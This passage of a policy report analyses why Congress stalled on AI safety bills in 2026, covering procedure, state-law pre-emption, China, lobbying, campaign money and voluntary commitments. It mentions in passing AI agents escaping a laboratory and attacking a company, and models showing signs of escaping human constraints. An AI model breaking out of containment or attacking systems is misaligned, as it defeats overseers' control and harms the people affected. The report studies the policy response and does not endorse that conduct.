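Under the normal process, Warner's bill would probably have gone first to the Commerce Committee. Cruz, as chairman, decides whether the committee holds a "markup", the session where members amend a bill and vote on it. If he does not schedule one, the bill usually goes no further. With his request on 29 September, Warner tried to skip this stage and all the later ones in the Senate.

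A bill that gets out of committee needs time on the Senate floor, and in practice Thune decides which bills get it. If opponents use every delay the rules allow, a single bill can take a week or more. In mid-September Thune's deputy, John Barrasso, saw no AI proposal heading for a vote and mentioned the other priorities on a tight schedule. At a policy lunch that week, Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in any depth.

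Ending debate on most bills takes the votes of 60 of the 100 senators. Republicans held 53 seats in 2026, and Democrats and their allies held 47. Even if all 47 had supported Warner, he would have needed 13 Republicans.

The House then has to pass the same text. Speaker Mike Johnson controls its agenda, and after the White House lunch he did not commit to any bill, promising only that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel" and "continue to assess and further deliberate". Members can force a vote without the Speaker's consent if 218 of them sign a discharge petition. Republicans had won only 220 seats in 2024, so a handful of them could have joined the Democrats to reach that number. But the bill must first have been in committee for 30 legislative days, which is a long time in a lame-duck session, and all the Democrats would have to support the text.

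A bill that passed Congress would still go to the president. In September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. Reuters took the post as an indication that he would not sign new rules. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which in the Senate means every Democrat and 20 Republicans.

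If a bill had a 70 per cent chance at each of these five points, and the chances were independent, it would become law about one time in six. The chances are linked, however, because a majority leader has little reason to give a week of floor time to a bill the president will probably veto, and a senator has little reason to anger the president over a bill that won't come up for a vote. An expected veto can therefore stop a bill at the first stage without anyone voting against it.

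### How everyone can want a bill and get none

Warner may well have been right that every senator wanted to move, but his remark is less encouraging than it sounds because senators could all want a bill and still disagree about whether it should override state laws. In a hypothetical Senate, 42 senators want strong federal rules that leave state laws in place, and would rather have no bill than one that overrides them. Another 45 want federal rules that override state laws, and would rather have no bill than one that doesn't. The remaining 13 would vote for either version.

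All 100 senators sincerely want a law. The first version gets 55 votes (42 plus 13) and the second gets 58 (45 plus 13). Both fall short of 60, so the Senate passes nothing. Either would have passed by a simple majority, so the failure in this example comes from the 60-vote rule combined with how senators rank the options.

A compromise could still work if each side conceded a little, but there was more than one dispute to settle. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found lawmakers "all over the map" even within their own parties. They disagreed, for instance, on which agency should be in charge. Warner chose the Commerce Department after first relying on the National Security Agency, Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department, and Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran gave the power to shut a model down to Homeland Security. Trahan wanted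 the work in the Commerce Department because the public could see it there, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus". The choice also matters to members because different committees oversee different departments, so it affects which members will supervise AI for years.

The sponsors also disagreed about the kill switch. Kennedy's version would leave control of it with the companies, while Lieu and Moran's would let the government order its use. Both sets of sponsors can say they support a kill switch, and voters would probably not notice the difference, but to a company that difference is most of what matters in the bill.

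### Pre-emption

The hardest of these disputes was over pre-emption, which lets a federal law override state laws on the same subject. A company cannot sensibly train one version of a frontier model for California and another for Texas, so supporters of pre-emption argue that the strictest state ends up making policy for the whole country, including for people who never voted for its legislators. They add that small developers will struggle more than Google to follow many different laws.

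Opponents reply that the states have acted while Congress has not. If Congress replaces state laws with a weak federal standard, a developer could have fewer duties than before, and Congress might not return to the subject for decades. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposes pre-emption if the federal standard is too weak, which implies that she might accept it in return for a strong one. On 7 October she published her own principles, which give the federal government a role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

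Cruz had already backed one failed attempt to block state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Cruz supported a Senate version tied to federal broadband money. He then agreed to a five-year compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect her state's law on imitating musicians' voices, but she withdrew a day later. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

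The vote makes the Senate look more united against pre-emption than it was. Cruz voted with the 99 once he knew he had lost. The measure was a moratorium that would have removed state rules without putting a federal rule in their place. Many senators who could not accept that might accept pre-emption in exchange for federal rules.

A few months later, Republicans tried again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws. In November 2025 they were "shopping" new language that they hoped to attach to that year's defence bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but they failed. In December Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funds. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so he still needed Congress. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress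 a legislative framework, which Warner said "lacks significant substance" (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026, *Warner Statement on the White House’s AI Legislative Framework*).

By the summer, the proposals looked more like a trade. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan proposed overriding state laws on AI development for three years, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). In return, large frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks covering, among other things, whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk". The Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar draft paired the new federal power to stop a release with a provision that would have blocked states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

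Within about a year, Republican negotiators had moved from ten years of pre-emption with nothing in return to three years with a federal duty attached. That suggests a deal is possible, but the two sides had not reached one by December. Some AI-safety groups and Democrats still disliked the pre-emption in Trahan's bill, although Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, cited her work as an example of what his party was doing. Both sides could also hope for better terms if they waited, because the Republican president was trying to weaken state laws without Congress and Democrats hoped for gains in the midterms.

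### The race with China

At the September hearing, Joni Ernst, a Republican from Iowa, acknowledged the fears about AI but said the country had to keep innovating. "What we don't want to do is fall behind China," she said, according to Roll Call. Rick Scott of Florida said that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life". In the House, Johnson warned that the United States would lose its edge under a moratorium on AI development.

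The argument against binding rules is that the country with the best AI will gain a military and economic advantage, that rules slow companies down, and that China will not slow down to match. If all of that is right, American rules give a rival government an advantage without making the world any safer. The argument deserves a serious answer, because an authoritarian government with far better AI agents would be dangerous to other countries.

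But whether the second step holds depends on the rule. Johnson was attacking a moratorium, and none of the bills in the table contains one. Warner's 45 days would add about two weeks for a company already giving the government the full 30 days of early access under the June executive order. The requirement might add no delay if the board ran its tests while the company ran its own. Reporting an incident within 30 days takes some staff time. A power to block releases could hurt a company much more, and the worry about China has more force there.

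Thune, who also doesn't want to lose to China, said Congress could set guardrails "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead". Warner made the same case in PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026). Security is also a reason for guardrails. Agents that break out of an American laboratory harm whoever is nearest, which in July was a US company. A developer that cannot contain its agents may also have trouble keeping out foreign spies.

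Statements from both governments that autumn bear on whether China would refuse to slow down. In September the United States and China agreed to open a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. China's economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering an AI system's whole life. The same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, ran an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Trump said after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were necessary. China's account of the meeting said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

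This makes it harder to claim that Beijing does not care about the danger. *Qiushi* is written mainly for the party's own officials, so the essay is hard to dismiss as a message for foreigners. But none of these statements shows that a Chinese company has slowed down or changed how it tests its agents. Trump gave no details of the guardrails, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, described an agreement on human control of military decisions that appears in no written statement from the talks. China also gains if American companies face limits that Chinese ones ignore. The statements are a reason to negotiate and to check what China does, but they don't show whether strict American rules would be safe without an agreement. The safety of modest rules hardly depends on one.

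### The case against hurrying

Cruz's warning about hasty legislation has more merit than his opponents acknowledged. Anyone drafting a law in July would have relied on OpenAI's mistaken first account of why the agents attacked. Warner had two more months, and the best-known clause in his bill still would not have applied to the model that did most of the damage.

Congress also seldom revises its laws. The main federal statute against hacking, which fits AI agents poorly, dates from 1986. A definition of "frontier model" based on how models are built in 2026 could be out of date within a year or two. Companies might then focus on meeting the letter of the rule, and officials might assume the problem was under control.

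Another concern is that a board that writes binding standards for a few companies, or an official who can stop a release, could use that power to favour one company over another. Future presidents would inherit the power whatever their views. Congress faced a similar situation when it passed the Patriot Act within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The government later relied on one section of the act to collect the phone records of millions of Americans, and Congress did not end that programme until 2015.

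These are strong reasons not to pass a bill creating a new regulator without amendments, but weaker reasons for holding no markup between July and the election. Members would find the gap for unreleased models in committee, and Cruz was the chair. The subject was not new to him or his partners. Aides said the draft built on an AI innovation and accountability bill that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress.

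The case for caution is also stronger for some parts of a bill than for others. Congress needs to know which models are dangerous before it creates a power to block them. Requiring developers to report incidents takes much less knowledge, and the reports would add to what is known, so it makes sense to pass that part early. Congress can also give a law an expiry date, as it did with parts of the Patriot Act, so that it has to reconsider the law later.

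Waiting is also risky, because Congress could end up writing a law in the week after a catastrophe. That law would probably be much hastier than anything Warner proposed. Schatz told reporters that the Senate should come back to Washington to deal with any "catastrophic event" involving AI that happened before the election.

### Why some alarming events lead to laws

*Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), by the economist Anthony Downs, describes how public concern about a problem rises and fades. At first only experts worry about it. Then an event alarms the public, and people demand a quick solution. They gradually learn that solving the problem would cost a lot of money or require sacrifices from people who benefit from things as they are. Interest fades, and another issue takes its place. After that, the problem gets only occasional attention, but the agencies and programmes the government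 set up while people still cared remain.

Downs thought this happens mainly to problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit many others, and stop being exciting. AI agent attacks fit the first two conditions fairly well, since they had hurt few people directly and a great many people use the products of the companies involved. The attacks do not yet fit the third, because OpenAI kept disclosing incidents and the share of Americans who named AI among their top five priorities nearly doubled between August and early October.

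That timing makes it hard to explain the stalled bills with Downs. The Senate talks broke down in September, while public attention was still rising. Fading interest may yet kill the bills, but it did not cause the failure before the election. Downs's point about what remains after attention fades may be more useful. By December, the alarm had produced a voluntary accord and a House caucus.

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied oil spills, earthquakes, hurricanes and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997). He used the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare and harmful event that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. Such events can push an issue up the agenda and help groups that already want change. Whether a law follows depends heavily on how well organised those groups are and whether they have a proposal ready.

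The July breach affected the agenda as Birkland would expect. It prompted letters and a hearing, and members were still citing it when they formed the caucus four months later. It also changed what they asked for. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing AI systems to the FRONTIER Act, an existing House bill, and have a committee take it up in September. Congress also had proposals to consider, since Warner had one ready on the day. The breach was a weaker focusing event in another respect, because the public could see little of it. Investigators reconstructed it from computer records, and several of the other incidents stayed secret for months.

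Birkland's best-known example of a disaster that led to a law is the Exxon Valdez, a tanker that spilled millions of gallons of oil off Alaska in March 1989. Television showed dead birds and blackened beaches. Congress had been arguing about liability for oil spills for some 14 years, and one of the main obstacles was whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. The spill made doing nothing much harder to defend, although the disagreement remained. The Oil Pollution Act still took another 17 months. Seventeen months from the Hugging Face breach would be December 2027, so it is too early to say that the breach failed to produce a law. Congress settled the oil dispute by letting the states keep their own liability rules, which is close to the opposite of what Cruz asked for on 29 September.

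## How far does industry influence explain the gap?

Critics of the AI companies say the bills stalled because the industry paid to stop them. Regulatory capture occurs when policy comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. The economist George Stigler's classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), argued that industries often want regulation because they can use it to keep competitors out. Mancur Olson, another economist, had already explained how a few companies can defeat millions of citizens. Each company has enough at stake to pay for a lobbyist, while no citizen gains enough from a single rule to spend weeks fighting for it.

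Regulatory capture is hard to prove. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued that showing a rule matches what one group wants is not enough, and Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) repeat the warning for AI in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. A critic also has to show that policy moved away from the public interest and that the industry was responsible. AI companies could have caused such a shift by lobbying, spending on elections or supplying knowledge that officials lack, or simply because the economy depends on their investment.

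### Lobbying

Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) totals the federal lobbying spending that companies are required to report. Issue One, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics, found that 11 large technology companies and their main trade associations spent $41.8 million in the first half of 2026, about 10 per cent more than a year earlier. Between April and June, Meta spent nearly $6 million, Alphabet (Google's parent company) $5.3 million, Anthropic $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. These four companies, Microsoft and Nvidia together paid 324 lobbyists, more than one for every two members of Congress.

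Lobbying spending rose again after the July breach. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million between July and September, 23 per cent more than in the previous quarter by its own count. Meta spent another $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). But companies also lobby more when Congress threatens to regulate them, so the increase may be as much a result of the new bills as a reason they failed.

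The totals also cover much more than AI safety. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI-related bills in this Congress, and Meta and Alphabet lobby on many subjects besides AI. The reports list the issues a company lobbied on, but not which side it took. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists AI safety standards and export controls among Anthropic's issues in the second quarter. Anthropic has argued for strict limits on selling advanced chips to China, while Nvidia wants to sell them, so the two companies' combined spending includes lobbying for opposing policies.

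Lobbying has also had its clearest apparent success on chip exports. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Nvidia spent $4.9 million on lobbying in 2025, seven times as much as in 2024, and that the White House reversed its ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. But Jensen Huang could make his case to the president in person, so the lobbyists may not have caused the reversal.

The political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues studied lobbying on 98 issues over four years in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They found only a weak link between how much money a side had and whether it won, partly because rich organisations often opposed each other. Defenders of the status quo had a large advantage whatever they spent. Both findings fit AI in 2026, when the companies disagreed with each other and opponents of any new law needed only to delay it.

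### Campaign money

A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025. It supports light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million.

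The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action (Gage, 2026, *The AI Factions*). Anthropic barred its money from being spent on elections, but Dario Amodei personally gave the network $1 million (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Both networks have separate arms for Democrats and Republicans.

Gage counted $72.3 million of spending by AI-focused super PACs in the 2026 elections, while Sataua cites a tracker that put it at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Of Gage's total, $27.9 million came from groups that want light regulation, and $44.4 million came from groups that want stronger safeguards or that campaign against the industry's political power. One safety campaigner was therefore wrong about spending on candidates when they told POGO that "all of the money is on the side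 of no regulation".

The public figures leave out some money. Leading the Future and its affiliates announced in April that they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). One affiliate doesn't have to name its donors, according to the tracking project Citation Needed.

The table shows some of the contests in which the networks spent money.

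| Contest | Money from the AI networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1m against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15m for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Groups linked to Leading the Future: $4.8m for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st District, House | Leading the Future: $590,428 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint lost |
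| Florida 25th District, House | Leading the Future: $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz (D). Public First: $857,426 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $274,485 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety, lost in June. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Bores's defeat may therefore do less to deter other legislators from writing similar laws. In Utah, Doug Fiefia had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, and he attacked AI super PACs in his campaign for the state Senate. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that he won.

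Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive general-election races that Gage lists, while Public First's Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost. Party probably explains these results better than AI money does. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that they won control of Congress. In October, Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

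When talks on the bipartisan safety bill broke down in September, Leading the Future still had tens of millions of dollars to spend, and senators did not know it would lose in November. The election results are good evidence that the money failed to win close races, but they do not rule out that some members of Congress had been afraid of it.

### What a link between money and votes can't show

Congress has held almost no votes that could be used to test whether legislators who received AI money voted the way their donors wanted. Ted Cruz stopped Mark Warner's bill with a single objection, so no other senator had to take a position on the record. The closest thing to a test came in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 against blocking state AI laws, even though several large technology companies had supported the block.

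Even with more votes, a correlation would be hard to interpret. Donors prefer candidates who already agree with them, so money can follow a legislator's views without changing them. Donors also like to back winners. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modelled itself, had a reported success rate of about 92 per cent in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

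Influence can also go unrecorded. If a legislator drops a bill because she fears hostile advertising, her decision will not appear in donation or voting records, and the PAC may never spend any money in her district.

Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of donations and congressional votes in *Why Is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). In roughly three-quarters of the results, donations had no statistically significant effect or appeared to reduce support for the donors' position. The evidence that donations buy access to officials is stronger. In an experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016), an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. It told some offices, chosen at random, that the attendees were donors, and described them to the rest only as constituents. Senior officials made themselves available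 three to four times as often for donors.

That distinction matters because the AI companies had plenty of access in 2026. Issue One reports that the White House intervened to spare Mark Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai from testifying at a Senate hearing on child safety planned for July. If the report is accurate, the two executives avoided public questions through access, without any vote in Congress.

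### Dependence on company expertise

Officials who don't understand a technology ask the people who do. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that this makes AI especially open to capture, because the companies that supply the expertise also have an interest in how the government uses it. Even if the advice is honest, an official who hears mostly from AI developers may come to think about the problem as they do.

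In 2024 Kevin Wei and three colleagues published an early study of industry influence, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* They interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry might capture American rules. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, which includes lobbying, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The experts worried mainly about weak rules, no rules, or rules that pursued some goals at the expense of others. The study provides a useful list of practices to look for, but 17 interviews cannot show how common those practices are. The experts described what they believed companies were doing, which doesn't establish that it changed a policy. The interviews also took place well before AI agents became front-page news.

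Tran and colleagues tested part of the idea with much more data. When a federal agency plans a rule or wants advice, it usually invites written comments from the public. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 government requests related to AI and used language models to extract the evidence that each one cited. Business comments contained less evidence than other comments of the same length, though they should have contained the most if companies captured agencies by flooding them with technical information. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law.

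The result counts against capture through public comments, and Tran and colleagues limit their conclusion to those. It doesn't count against the kind of capture that matters most for agent attacks, in which companies influence officials through meetings and through information that only they hold. Only OpenAI could supply the logs of its July test, for example, whereas anyone can cite a published paper.

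Congress could also get expert advice without the companies. None of the five witnesses at Josh Hawley's hearing worked for an AI developer, and they gave senators several workable proposals. The White House relied more on the industry. Issue One names Zuckerberg, Huang, Andreessen and Larry Ellison of Oracle as members of the White House's AI advisory council. Huang and Zuckerberg had publicly played down the danger of runaway AI, and Andreessen was among the largest donors to Leading the Future.

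### The economic stake

In *The Market as Prison* (1982), the political scientist Charles Lindblom described a form of business power that needs no lobbyists. Governments depend on companies to invest and create jobs. If a law makes investment less attractive, companies invest less, the economy suffers and voters blame the government. Politicians expect this, so they avoid such laws even if no one threatens them.

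AI gives politicians good reason to think this way. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was about 4 per cent of the American economy in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 per cent of its growth. The 92 per cent figure overstates how much growth depended on AI, because companies import much of the equipment and other investment might have grown faster without the boom. A sharp fall in AI shares would also have hurt many people's retirement savings, because by late 2025 seven technology companies made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) put the value of OpenAI and of Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each in September.

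Trump made Lindblom's argument on the day of the White House lunch. He said the companies would "be forced to go overseas" if people kept opposing data centres (Kinnard, 2026, *'We can't stifle it'*). He had also called AI bigger than the industrial revolution. A president who believes that has reason to oppose strict rules even without donations. Many voters also want growth, so it would be unfair to assume that every politician who worries about investment is serving the industry.

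But the economic stake explains too little of the gap. If fear of losing investment were the main obstacle, Congress should have found it easier to pass rules that cost companies almost nothing. A duty to report serious incidents, for example, would be unlikely to make anyone cancel a data centre. Yet Congress didn't pass even the cheap rules. Meanwhile, voters in about 40 local measures chose to restrict data centres, even though this cost their towns investment.

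### Business power on the front pages

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. In a hostile takeover, someone buys control of a company against its managers' wishes. The rules affect thousands of jobs, but the public seldom pays attention to them. Culpepper found that organised managers usually got the rules they wanted. He thought their main advantages were skilled lobbying and legislators' willingness to defer to them, rather than campaign donations.

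He called this "quiet politics". Managers lose much of their advantage when an issue becomes prominent, because party leaders see a chance to win votes and journalists look for other opinions. A company's expertise then counts for less against public demand.

The fight over data centres followed this pattern closely. Once people connected the buildings with their electricity bills, the industry lost almost everywhere that voters could decide. Its super PACs seem to have noticed the change in public mood. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that an earlier Leading the Future advertisement in Texas presented its candidate as a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI. The industry would presumably have said what it wanted if it had expected voters to support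 it.

AI agents are a harder case. Culpepper judged an issue's prominence largely by press coverage, and by that measure AI agents were very prominent in September 2026, yet the Senate talks collapsed that month. One answer is that Culpepper expected parties and elected leaders to decide prominent issues, and did not expect the public to win every time. In this case, they disagreed about state laws and the president opposed new rules.

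Another answer is that an issue can get wide public attention even though many of the decisions within it get little. Attacks by AI agents on companies make headlines, but few people follow an argument over whether auditors should report to a board committee or to a government agency. The companies had far more influence over these less visible decisions, and a private dinner conversation involving Zuckerberg led to the text of the Joint Commitment. Culpepper's account still works for AI if one applies it to each decision separately.

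### Whose preferences count

Some people argue more broadly that the American public rarely gets its way on anything. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested this in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), probably the most widely quoted study of the subject. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people supported a proposed change in federal policy. For each proposal, they estimated the support of a person with a middle income and one richer than 90 per cent of Americans. They also recorded which major interest groups supported or opposed it and whether the government adopted it within four years.

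The preferences of middle-income people, affluent people and interest groups each seemed to influence policy when considered separately. When Gilens and Page put all three into one statistical model, the preferences of middle-income people had almost no effect, while the other two had substantial effects. Many newspapers concluded that the United States was an oligarchy.

Affluent and middle-income people usually want the same things, which makes it hard to separate their influence on policy. Their preferences had a correlation of about 0.78, where 1 would be a perfect match. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found in the same data that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90 per cent of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle class 47 per cent. Gilens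 has replied that the affluent do much better on the questions where the two groups are far apart. So the rich may have more influence, but the middle class often gets what it wants because the rich want it too.

Differences of opinion between rich and average citizens probably don't explain the gap between concern and government action on AI safety. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent of adults supported mandatory safety standards. Even if all of the other 14 per cent were in the richer half of the population, 72 per cent of that half would still support the standards. If Gilens and Page are right, support from the well-off should have helped the bills.

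Two less famous results from Gilens and Page fit this case better. Interest groups had an effect of their own, although here they were on both sides. Change was also difficult for everybody, since the government adopted a proposal only about 45 per cent of the time even when four-fifths of affluent people favoured it. It is therefore quite normal that a popular AI bill fails to pass in its first five months, and Gilens and Page allowed four years for a proposal to be adopted.

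### An industry that disagrees

In September 2026, AI industry leaders argued in public about whether their own work should slow down, whereas simple accounts of capture assume that the industry wants one thing. Amodei warned in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that competition could push companies to build more powerful models faster than people could assess and control them. Altman endorsed this position, according to Open Magazine's *Trump to Meet AI Leaders as Amodei, Altman Call for Slower Development*. Musk also wanted safety measures to have time to catch up. Kinnard reported that Huang and Zuckerberg played down the fear of runaway AI and stressed that each company was responsible for the safety of its own products.

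Their businesses may explain part of this. Nvidia sells chips to companies that are racing one another, so a slower race could mean fewer orders. Anthropic markets itself partly on safety. But money alone doesn't easily explain why OpenAI stopped the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the White House lunch. Nor does it easily explain why, as Axios reported in November, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest models, even though they had a financial interest in the releases.

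In September, OpenAI urged Congress to pass AI safety legislation, while its president, Greg Brockman, remained one of the biggest donors to a network that wants light regulation. Brockman gave the money personally, so OpenAI can say that his politics are his own, but a senator could still reasonably have been unsure what the company wanted.

The government did not act like a captured regulator, either. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about their security incidents, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

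### Which rules the companies want

A company gives up little by asking for regulation in vague terms. In Washington in July, Altman told reporters he was "certainly" supportive of legislation on AI and cybersecurity. He thought the government should be able to test models with new levels of capability, but he did not commit to mandatory vetting, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026). A law that lets the government test a model is very different from one that bars its release until it passes.

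Companies can also want a strict law for selfish reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an audit programme costs every developer $50 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.25 per cent of its revenue on audits, while a start-up with $25 million would owe twice its revenue. The large company might support the law for that reason, which would fit Stigler's theory of regulation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the risk of regulatory capture as an argument against having a central AI regulator.

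The dispute over a coordinated slowdown shows how hard it is to separate good motives from selfish ones. AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors, so that they could slow down together. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", business slang for protecting a company from competition.

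The request responds to a real problem, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to rivals. Each company may therefore keep up its pace even if it would prefer that all of them slowed down. An agreement could solve this, but it could also let today's leaders keep their lead, raise prices and decide for themselves when the danger had passed. Congress could reduce that risk by giving the exemption an expiry date and limiting it to safety measures that an independent body approves. It could also write rules that apply only to the largest developers, as Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed, so that start-ups would not bear the cost.

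If a single set of federal rules replaced state laws, small developers might gain the most. But if the federal rules were weak, the largest developers would also benefit, because they would escape the state laws most likely to apply to them.

### Where capture fits best

The best case for capture is the executive order that, according to Semafor, Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks persuaded Trump to call off, because the policy changed soon after they intervened. But OpenAI reportedly supported the order, so one part of the industry defeated another. Capture also explains the Joint Commitment fairly well, because the companies helped write promises they could break without penalty.

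Industry influence explains the stalled bills less well. Cruz, who blocked Warner's bill, wants a national standard that deals with the differences between state laws, and Leading the Future wants something similar. But he was already backing pre-emption in the first half of 2025, before Leading the Future launched, so its money cannot be why he first took that position. Earlier lobbying by technology companies might have helped persuade him.

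## Do voluntary safety commitments work, and do they delay law?

With the bills stalled, the Joint Commitment was the main federal response to the summer's attacks. Its value depends on whether companies keep promises they face no penalty for breaking, and on whether such promises make a law less likely. An earlier set of promises, made to a previous president, provides some evidence on whether companies keep them.

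### The promises of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to protect their models' weights from theft.

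The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) stated that the companies intended their commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Jeff Zients, then Biden's chief of staff, promised to use "every lever" to enforce them and added, "we do need legislation". But Michigan Public (2023) reported that there was no exact plan for holding a company to account if it fell short.

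Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect employees who might steal its models. A company got a point only if it had published enough evidence itself. Two researchers separately answered all 30 questions for each company and agreed on 76 per cent of the answers. The whole team settled the rest.

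The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 76.7. Apple scored lowest with 13.3, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Of the six companies that signed the Joint Commitment, all but xAI had also signed in 2023, and those five averaged 71 per cent. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where companies averaged 17 per cent and 11 of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

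A zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because it means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish any, and a company with excellent security has good reason to keep the details from potential thieves. Still, at least one company had met each of the three security indicators with public evidence, so the others could probably have disclosed something.

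The scoring was generous in other ways. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either.

The study also can't show whether the promises changed what companies did. All 16 published what their models could do, which any company selling a model would want to do anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the next eight averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices were already closer to the commitments.

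The 53 per cent is therefore roughly the share of the promises that an outsider could confirm, which is disappointing for promises made publicly to a president. The study attributes this mainly to the design of the commitments, because they were vague and nobody had set up a way to monitor them. It recommends that future commitments be precise and that companies report publicly on what they have done, perhaps six months after signing.

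### What the Joint Commitment had produced by December

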